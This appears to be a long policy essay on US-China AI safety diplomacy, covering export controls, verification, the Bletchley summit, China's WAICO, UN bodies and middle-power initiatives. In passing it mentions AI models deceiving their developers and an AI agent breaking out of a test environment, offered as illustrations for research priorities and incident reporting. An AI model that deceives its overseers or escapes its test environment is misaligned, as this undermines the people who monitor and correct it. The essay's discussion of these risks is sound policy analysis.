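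Singer rejects the exchange even though he supports talks, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the discussion. The two-country example in the previous section helps to explain why. If a precaution saves China 2.5 units, China gains by taking it even without American chips, so offering them would achieve nothing extra. If the precaution saves only 1.5, China would lose 0.5 by acting alone, and chips worth more than that could in principle change its decision. But Washington would have to know whether China had acted, and it could not recover chips already delivered. Delivering them in instalments would help only if inspectors could tell at each stage whether China was complying.

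Singer also thinks China needs less persuading than it did in 2024. He points to the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his own company's. If Chinese scientists already take these dangers seriously, the United States has less reason to offer their government incentives to do so.

### Promises that are hard to check

McGuire's second objection, which does not depend on chips, is that any agreement limiting Chinese AI would be impossible to verify and that China would probably break it. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show what a data centre is computing, and a laboratory can copy a finished model in secret.

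McGuire expects Beijing to see such an agreement as arms control, which it has long distrusted. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after that crisis, in 1963, Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on a hotline and on limiting nuclear tests. McGuire considers the 2024 American-Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons sensible but a poor precedent, because he can think of no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

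McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments but gives no examples. Critics of Chinese promises often cite two that Xi made in Washington on 25 September 2015, but neither was an arms control treaty.

In 2015 Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a steep fall in intrusions by groups based in China, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with hacking companies around the world. American officials said China had broken the agreement, which Beijing denied. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that Britain and its allies also blamed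 Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage against governments, so not every later hack was a breach.

The other promise concerned the artificial islands China was building in the disputed Spratly group in the South China Sea. Xi said at a press conference that China had no intention of militarising them. In March 2022 Admiral John Aquilino, then the senior American commander in the region, said China had fully militarised at least three, with missiles, jamming equipment and fighter aircraft. Beijing describes its installations there as defensive, and no agreed text defined militarisation.

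These cases support the sceptics, but they don't show that verification is the main problem. Anyone with satellite images could see China arming the islands, and this did not stop it. The hacking agreement was harder to monitor, yet it may have had some effect for a time, perhaps because Washington had threatened sanctions just before Xi's visit. In this small sample, vague wording and the lack of a penalty seem at least as damaging as secrecy.

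This objection does not apply to the exchange of safety practices that MacCarthy and Schonander propose, because the exchange involves no commitments that either side could break. The 1963 hotline did not need inspectors either, and Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct line for serious AI incidents. An agreement to pace AI development would still need verification.

McGuire thinks that if the United States had a much larger lead, China would accept limits and comply with them, because superior American models could detect cheating. He doesn't explain how the models would do that. If they could, verification would be difficult today but not impossible in principle.

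### Slowing the side that keeps its word

An agreement that nobody can verify may constrain an open society more than a closed one. If both governments promised to delay a powerful model, an American company that broke the promise would risk leaks to the press, lawsuits and hearings in Congress. A Chinese laboratory would probably risk less exposure. The United States could then fall behind China by complying.

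Trump seems to share this concern. He agreed with Xi on the incident line but was reluctant to add other guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Other sceptics argue that the American lead itself makes AI safer. An Anthropic policy memo from May, as summarised by Domino Theory, argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Bessent said at the time that China would not be having the same discussions if it were ahead. McGuire thinks much tighter controls could extend the lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.

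This argument counts against a mutual slowdown but not against the new dialogue, which Bessent described as a way to exchange testing practices and send warnings. A lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of the extra time for safety work. American companies race against one another as well as against China, so they might release models just as quickly with a two-year lead. Anthropic would also gain commercially from tighter controls, because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones.

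It is also uncertain how much the controls can achieve. McGuire estimated the gap at eight months. Seven months later, Raschka estimated it at about three, although the two estimates may not measure the same thing. McGuire would blame any narrowing on the loopholes, including remote access, that his plan was meant to close. The November rule will test that explanation, unless distillation from American models hides its effect.

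### Recognition for a surveillance state

Former British prime minister Liz Truss objected on moral as well as practical grounds when Britain invited China to the 2023 Bletchley summit. She wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, that China had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions" and regarded AI as a means of state control. HuffPost UK published extracts in *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. On this view, a government that uses AI to track and censor its citizens should not gain respectability by helping to write principles for the responsible use of AI.

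Her letter gave little detail, but in 2019 Human Rights Watch described a police app in Xinjiang that gathered personal data on residents, many of them Uyghur Muslims, and flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention such systems.

Jonathan Berry, Britain's AI minister at the time, replied that the summit was about safety and that Britain would share advances in the technology only with allies, according to City AM's *UK minister*. His reply addresses the worry that inviting China would help it build better AI, but not the worry that it would give the Chinese government recognition. A stronger reply is that excluding China would not have freed anyone from surveillance, but would have left a major developer of AI out of a discussion about catastrophes. How much recognition China gains also depends on the format.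 A closed meeting on testing models for biological risks gives Beijing much less to publicise than a signed declaration of shared values does.

### Democracies first and the Bletchley invitation

Truss also urged Sunak to work with allies instead. Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, had made the same case at greater length before the summit. It argued that democracies still disagreed about many of the issues and had little to gain from including a hostile government with a history of subverting international institutions. If they settled their differences first, China could not play one against another and would face a common position. Project Syndicate's *Whose AI Revolution?* argued that Britain's biggest decision was whether to invite China or host the G7 and other countries that wanted liberal democracy to shape the digital world.

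Britain at first suggested inviting only "like-minded" governments, then decided to invite China, reportedly despite American, EU and Japanese objections. The disagreement with Japan was public by late August, when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered it in *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023). In her letter the week before the summit, Truss cited Britain's 2020 decision to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks (*UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*) and wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed there. Sunak answered that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

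GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* records that its specialist contributors were also divided over inviting China. China's presence might put off other participants, increase discord and prevent discussion of some subjects. Side meetings without China could reduce these problems.

Britain more or less adopted that compromise. China sent a vice-minister. On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller session that Britain described as a meeting of "like-minded" representatives. According to Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, China also attended that day, although Britain did not publicise it. The main result was a non-binding agreement on testing models, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes as covering eight leading companies and eleven other participants, including the United States, the EU and Japan. China did not join, and its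 technology ministry declined to say why.

The worst predictions did not come true. US Vice President Kamala Harris and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen attended the summit despite reported objections from their side. The French president and German chancellor stayed away, but there is no sign that China was the reason. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, judged that Sunak had survived the controversy. China's presence did not stop the democracies from reaching their own agreement on AI testing.

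Truss's prediction that China would not keep its word is harder to judge, because the Declaration required so little of its signatories. Supporters of the democracies-first view can also point out that the more practical agreement did not include China. Bletchley therefore suggests that democracies can organise among themselves and talk to China in the same week, at least when those talks produce only general principles.

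Waiting for the democracies to agree could take a long time. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers. American partners and allies protested, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. A November 2026 rule repealed most of it but also imposed new licence requirements on Brazil and Indonesia, two democracies that a common front against China would need.

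## China's official position

Since 2023, the Chinese government has held that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and that the rules should come from the UN, not from a few rich countries that keep the technology to themselves. This position is the basis for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025. Brazil and Indonesia signed an agreement in Shanghai to create WAICO in July 2026, before Washington issued its November chip rule.

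### The documents

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting on China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The Bletchley summit opened two weeks later. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) is a short statement of principles. The ministry's longer *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) came out in July 2025 at an annual AI conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points cover subjects including computing infrastructure, data and technical standards.

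The next Shanghai conference ran from 17 to 20 July 2026. Xi attended for the first time, the German broadcaster DW reported, and opened it with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026). The Chinese news site Jiemian carried the hosts' 15-point summary, the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Participants do not sign a chair's statement, so the attendance of people from more than 100 countries and international organisations doesn't show that they agreed with all 15 points.

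### What China asks for

In the Initiative, China says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". A "social system" includes a form of government, so a one-party state would have the same standing as a democracy. The democracies-first view is nearly the opposite, since it treats a country's political system as a reason to leave it out. China also wants companies that supply AI abroad to obey local law, and it opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

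China's preference for the UN follows from the same principle. In 2023 China supported UN discussions on a new international institution to govern AI. The Action Plan calls the UN the "main channel" for closing the digital divide and backs two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China also has a practical interest in working through the UN, because developing countries hold a majority in the General Assembly and Beijing has more support among them than among G7 members.

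China offers these countries help in building up their own AI. In July Xi promised 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU, and AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The training is modest in scale, at about seven places a year for each member of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. But the training pledge includes a number that others can check, which is rare in these documents.

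China also presents open-source AI as a way to share the technology. In 2023 it called for AI to be available to the public on open-source terms, but later texts add qualifications. The Action Plan covers safety guidelines for open-source communities and the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources. In the chair's statement, the hosts added respect for "the independent choices of enterprises", which leaves companies free to keep a model closed.

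Open models also suit Chinese industry. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, the economist Alicia García Herrero describes a strategy of making Chinese open-weight models the global default, especially where cost matters more than small gains in performance. She thinks the strategy's weakness is commercial, since nobody can charge much for a model anyone can download.

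The Initiative demands that AI stay under human control and calls for testing based on levels of risk. The demand for control became more specific in 2026, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Shanghai hosts warned that frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asked leading companies to do their research "with prudence". They also called for defined limits on what AI agents may decide, a way to trace what agents do, and global crisis management and emergency response. Xi spoke of constantly refining measures to "forestall loss of control". But none of these texts sets a capability level at which a company must stop, or names anyone to judge whether it has been prudent.

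Openness and control are also hard to combine. Once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot trace how others use their copies or take the copies back. Safety guidelines for open-source communities would help only before release, or with users who choose to follow them.

China also objects to restrictions on technology. The Initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Xi added in Shanghai that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. US chip controls are the obvious target, though neither text names the United States.

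### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the July 2025 conference. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and 28 other countries signed the same day. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia. On 10 November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported 38 founding members.

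SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) names 37 of them. It counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). None belongs to the EU or the G7. India is not on the list, nor is Thailand, although its prime minister attended the conference. Only four of the 37 (China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya) also signed the Bletchley Declaration.

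WAICO was not yet fully operating in November. Xinhua reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first signatory to do so. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. EconoTimes reported on 10 November that preparations were continuing.

According to the law professor Magliveras (2026), who reviewed the agreement article by article, WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. It is meant to match members that need AI products with members that supply them, help countries build their own capacity, encourage joint research and open-source projects, and bring members' development strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. It will also work with the UN and other international bodies. None of the functions Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, test a model without its developer's consent or penalise a member.

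A Council of all WAICO members will make decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum. It tries to reach consensus, but if it can't, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision. With only the first three members, two would make a quorum and both would have to agree. Magliveras warns that if few countries ratify, WAICO could in effect become a bilateral arrangement.

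Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and outside governments, provided this does not distort the organisation's purposes. Any state may apply to join, and a member may leave with a year's notice.

WAICO is in some tension with China's support for the UN. In the chair's statement, the Shanghai hosts worried about the fragmentation of AI governance, but WAICO is independent of the UN. China's answer is that it will follow the UN Charter and help the UN play its part. Magliveras partly blames the UN itself, whose current AI initiatives cannot produce binding law.

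Outside experts also disagree about what WAICO is for. In the CEIAS collection, Veronika Blablová argues that, on the evidence so far, it mainly brings together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that most people wrongly see it as a body for setting norms. If she is right, its members will judge it more by the training, equipment and services they receive than by the principles in its founding agreement.

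### How Chinese scholars differ

None of these documents explains what China wants from talks with the United States. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, made this criticism publicly shortly before the September talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wrote that Beijing had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the dialogue and had left much of it to be shaped by the Americans. She proposed one of her own, using three categories from the international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio leads:

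- **Misuse** by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. The governments could agree on kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also work together against fraud and deepfakes.
- **Malfunction** of advanced systems. A joint technical group would meet regularly to compare testing methods, incident reports and release practices.
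- **Systemic risk**, meaning harm to society at large. Xiao suggests protecting children, and dealing with AI's effects on jobs and education.

Xiao considers misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, but thinks systemic risk may be the least politically sensitive category. That is probably true of child safety. But cooperation on systemic risk would also do the least to prevent the catastrophes that American advocates of talks worry about, so a dialogue that began there could produce agreements without making either country much safer.

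Her conditions are that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue and stop describing every AI development as part of a rivalry. She also says scientists need places to meet, online or in third countries, where taking part will not lead to a visa refusal later or embarrass their employers. Washington's November chip rule was the kind of step she had warned against, although it came before a meeting of presidents rather than a session of the AI dialogue.

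Xiao also sees a gap between expertise and authority in both countries. Companies and universities understand the most advanced models, but governments would have to manage a crisis. She would therefore start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build a more formal crisis channel later.

Other scholars set different priorities. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, compiles views published around the May summit. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, wanted to build on the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons, first by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and then by adding practical rules. He also favoured agreeing on "red lines", which MacCarthy and Schonander consider premature.

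Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai is more concerned with who sets the terms. She supports exchanges on testing and incident reports, but only if they are reciprocal. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also insists that global governance must include developing countries, not just a few technological powers. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, took nearly the opposite view, arguing that only China and the United States have the capacity to drive the world towards effective governance. That position is more consistent with talks with Washington than with the official language of equal participation.

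Chinese and American supporters of dialogue disagree more sharply about chips. The Americans would rather set export controls aside, but Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. This partly supports McGuire's suspicion that Beijing connects safety with access to technology. But the paper also says that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers insecure, which would make chips less useful as an American bargaining tool.

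### Scientists who warn of extinction

Some prominent Chinese scientists describe the danger of AI in much stronger terms than their government does. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, in the short term as well as the long term. In April 2026 he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safe enough to rule out catastrophe. The computer scientist Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent large models would deceive people, and called for attention to "existential risks".

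The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that also warns of extinction from AI, quotes these remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, so its selection doesn't show how common such views are in China. None of the official documents described above mentions extinction. Xi's phrase "loss of control" comes closest, but he does not say how bad the result could be.

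The scientists are not dissidents, however. Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, and Xue publicly endorsed the questions Xi raised in Shanghai, according to Fudan University (2026).

MIRI calls the Association China's AI safety institute. It is a network of research institutions with no publicly known power to write rules, order a test or stop a company from releasing a model. Those powers lie with government departments such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which registers AI services before companies offer them to the public. Foreign institutes can discuss tests with senior Chinese scientists through the Association, but those scientists would have to persuade officials to turn any agreement into policy. The Association's American counterpart, CAISI, cannot block a model by itself either, but it is part of a government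 department.

### The charge of self-interest and the replies

The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), calls China's programme "largely self-serving". Its main charges are that China wants to catch up on the technology and export illiberal values.

On the first charge, ASPI's article quotes the law professor Henry Gao, who says China wants access to foreign models, talent, chips and research "because that is what it needs at this stage". It also argues that Xi's complaint about national security is hypocritical, because Beijing has used trade, data and rare earths for strategic advantage. Gao's explanation fits the documents well and suggests that China might become less generous if it took the lead in AI. But a clinic in Kenya can use a free Chinese model whatever Beijing's motive for releasing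 it.

ASPI's second charge, that the norms China promotes in developing countries will disregard human and political rights, is harder to prove. That overstates the texts, because in the Initiative China lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values and opposes discrimination by ethnicity or belief, though it may not mean by those words what a Western government would. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that an organisation that trains officials, brings governments together and coordinates standards gradually shapes what they accept as good practice, which members can then promote in more powerful forums. WAICO has barely begun, so nobody can yet test his prediction.

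ASPI also doubts that China will succeed. China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but few countries supported it. WAICO has already attracted more support, with 38 founding members within four months of the first signing. Joining it is also a much smaller commitment, since members do not have to give up a weapon or any other technology.

Chinese commentators had defended the programme before ASPI's article appeared. In the Xinhua column *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, Liang (2025) described the Action Plan as the product of broad international consensus. In *A new paradigm*, Liu (2025) wrote that China had initiated the plan jointly with "global partners". Both claims are assertions, and neither answers the charge about rights.

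The Fudan University analysis of the May summit offers a better reply. It quotes Scott Bessent as saying that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". If exporting values is wrong, both powers are at fault. This doesn't answer ASPI's main point, that the two sets of values don't deserve equal respect, but a government that wants neither set may reasonably prefer to deal with both suppliers.

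Supporters outside China talk more about development than about values. The RCC, a regional communications body with six members in WAICO, including Russia and Kazakhstan, welcomed WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as a step towards "balanced rules of the game" that take account of countries still building their digital capacity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. In a speech transcribed by the United Nations, he called the 2023 Initiative a strong message of Chinese "commitment and leadership" and WAICO its natural development. Some of his praise was courtesy, since he was speaking as Xi's guest.

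Blablová gives more practical reasons for joining: WAICO may bring its members AI capabilities they lack, and frequent changes in American policy make China look like the more predictable partner. Washington's November rule, which covered Malaysia as well as Brazil and Indonesia, probably strengthened that impression among WAICO's members.

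## The case for routes that do not run through Washington

Some governments want their own contacts with Beijing on AI, regardless of US-China relations. Middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic or technical weight but few frontier developers, can talk to China directly. Any state can also work through the UN.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave the usual reason in a speech to a forum in Doha on 5 December 2026. "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere," she said, according to the Associated Press's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Knight and Singer argue for American talks with China from much the same premise. The premise supports British talks equally well, since a warning Beijing gives Washington may not reach London in time, or at all.

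### Britain's dialogue with China

Singer (2024) argued for British talks with China in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, seven months before they began. He wanted the two countries to consider three proposals from a statement by Chinese and Western scientists: agreements on preparing for emergencies, a framework for halting work on models that show certain levels of risk, and money for independent research on verifying developers' safety tests. He left out rules on content because Chinese law requires AI-generated text to reflect "core socialist values", and he wanted Britain to screen technical exchanges for anything that would make Chinese models more capable. He also thought Britain could be a bridge between Washington and Beijing, as he believed it had been at Bletchley.

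China and Britain met in Beijing on 20 May 2025 for what the newsletter AI Safety in China called their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, chaired it with Chris Jones, a science and technology director at the British Foreign Office. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists other Chinese participants from the state planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, and British officials from the science, business and cabinet departments and the embassy. The Chinese delegation therefore included people with power over companies, which the scientists in China's AI safety association lack.

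The stated results were thin. Both sides supported further exchanges and "practical cooperation". They agreed to keep in touch on global AI governance, carry out the Global Digital Compact (a 2024 UN agreement) and help developing countries build capacity. The ministry reported no joint testing, no incident channel and no date for another meeting. The agreed items are close to China's own priorities, though a Chinese record might emphasise those anyway.

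It is doubtful that a second round took place. *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (MLex, 2026), from a regulatory news service, describes a meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2026, but the chairs, the Chinese and British bodies and the results all match those of the meeting on 20 May 2025. It also gives Jones the same title, director of technology and analysis, as *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (Sun, 2025), a report by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN from a year earlier. MLex published its item at 12:37 p.m. Beijing time, which is early for the official account of a meeting held that day.

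Thirteen days later the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi. *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI among the fields in which Cooper wanted deeper cooperation but does not mention a recent AI dialogue. MLex said the meeting was on a Wednesday, which matches the date in 2026 but not in 2025, though an editor who mistook the old statement for a new one would also have written "Wednesday". MLex most likely reissued the 2025 statement by accident, and without a separate record from either government the second round is unconfirmed.

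Metreweli's speech suggests the dialogue had not gone far by December. She called for cooperation with China on crisis hotlines, incident reporting and safety testing, but said China remained a security challenge for Britain. She announced no agreement or timetable, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). Washington and Beijing had already agreed on an incident line in September, so the route through Washington was faster here, despite its interruptions. Britain still has reason to want its own line. That week Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that a cyberattack on the government department that pays benefits had been "AI-enabled". He did not link it to China, but during such an attack British officials might want to ask Beijing about it directly.

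The EU also discussed AI with China, at a digital dialogue in Beijing in September 2023, and France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance when Xi visited Paris in May 2024. France then hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, where China signed the final statement and the United States and Britain refused to. A European host can therefore get China's signature without America's. The summit also showed that Britain, the main candidate for an independent channel, may end up on Washington's side of a dispute.

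### The UN dialogue and scientific panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for governments and others, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to supply them with evidence. Neither body can make binding rules. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international forum on AI at which all 193 member states had a seat. The paper also reports that the organisers consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

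That difference affects what the UN can contribute to talks about dangerous AI. Most governments in the General Assembly lack computing power and trained staff, and they are likely to care more about getting AI than about restraining it. A UN process may keep China involved because much of the process deals with subjects other than catastrophic risk.

The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. In their preliminary report, the members write that governments need evidence before they act, but that clear evidence may come too late for action to help. They estimate that the length of software task an AI agent can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling agents lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

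The United States was cool towards both bodies. In February 2026 it voted against the appointment of the panel's members, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. It attended in Geneva at working level, where Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official speaking for the EU, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

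China had voted for the panel, and it has put most of its effort at the UN into capacity-building. China and Zambia lead a group of states on the subject, whose meeting in New York in May drew more than 120 representatives, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). At a neighbouring UN summit during the week of the Geneva session, a Chinese government research institute launched an initiative to pool model tests and computing resources for benchmarking. In August the UN's deputy secretary-general travelled to Xi'an for a conference on AI and human development. Sun Xiaobo, by then the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, also spoke there (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026)). British officials who met him in 2025 would therefore deal with the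 same man in both settings.

Experts who discussed the summer's meetings on 23 July had mixed views of the Dialogue, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues that does not name the speakers. More than one saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. The panel has a three-year remit, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

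### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore tried to get around these difficulties by asking scientists what they needed to find out, rather than seeking agreement between governments. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, American universities, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that May. Its organisers included Xue Lan, of China's AI safety association, and Bengio.

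The document lists research problems in three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure what a model can do and how much harm it could cause. Development covers building systems that behave as their designers specify. Control covers monitoring a system once it is running and intervening when it goes wrong. The participants also looked for work that competitors would gain from sharing, such as some methods of verification.

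A research agenda of this sort avoids most political questions because it doesn't require anyone to decide who should obey which rule. American and Chinese scientists can both want a better way to detect that a model is deceiving its developers, whatever they think of chip controls or free speech. Some political disagreements still arise when they try to measure harm. Testing whether a model helps to make a nerve agent produces much the same result in Beijing and London, unlike testing for harmful political content. The Consensus also didn't commit any government or company to pay for the research, which is one reason so many people could agree to it.

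### Minimum viable interoperability

Costa Rica made a more practical proposal in Geneva, which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) develops. Willing countries would aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Interoperability here means that regulators can use one another's information while keeping their own laws. The proposal has five parts:

- **Shared terms**, so that "incident" or "agent" has one meaning in every report.
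- **Comparable risk classes**, so that an official can tell which category in one country corresponds to a given category in another.
- **Consistent documentation** of what a model is and how its developer tested it.
- **Compatible incident reports**, which officials in several countries could combine and search.
- **Multilingual tests**, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili or Vietnamese.

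A shared scale for classifying AI risks would reduce the number of conversions needed between national systems. If ten countries classify risks differently and each pair works out its own conversion, they need 45 conversions (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If each country instead maps its classes onto one shared scale, they need only ten. A developer in a small country could then test a model once and show the results to all ten regulators, without paying for ten certifications.

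Incident reports have the clearest safety benefit. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment in Brazil and a similar one does so in Kenya a month later, the two reports could reveal a common fault, but only if both countries record the same facts and count an escape as an incident even when it does no damage. As participants in the July discussion noted, New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident for this reason, and they did not need a federal law to do it.

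Chatham House considers these measures technical enough to survive geopolitical tension. That is plausible for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but less so for any risk class that covers speech. Chatham House also accepts that the plan could not bind the United States or China, or compete with the US-led Pax Silica (a partnership on chip and AI supply chains) and the China-led WAICO. If handled badly, the plan could add to the fragmentation by creating one more set of standards.

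### What middle powers can change on their own

The main objection to these routes is that the countries pursuing them do not build the systems they want to make safe. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The other 191 UN members share the remaining 10 percent or so. None of them can order a laboratory in California or Hangzhou to stop training a model or to show them the model's weights.

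Chatham House has also published a much gloomier analysis than its article on Geneva. In that account, the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential weights. Middle powers worry about losing access to frontier AI, which makes them less willing to regulate it strictly. AI laboratories also far outspend them. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over its first two years, less than the largest laboratories spend in a week.

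The usual argument that middle powers have leverage begins with market access. A company that wants European customers has to follow European law, whatever its own government thinks, and most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But the code is not binding, few countries have copied the EU's approach, and in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Suppliers can also withhold access. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica wanted assurances that they would keep getting American models. A threat to shut out one supplier is more credible if the buyer can turn to another, so competition between American and Chinese companies probably gives middle powers more leverage than their size alone would.

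Testing expertise gives them something to offer. Britain can test a Chinese open-weight model without asking Beijing, as it did with Kimi K3, whereas foreign testers can examine a closed American model in depth only if the company lets them. But outsiders usually test open models after release, when a dangerous result is of limited use. "Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said in Doha (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She therefore asked developers to admit outside testers earlier, which still requires the developers' consent.

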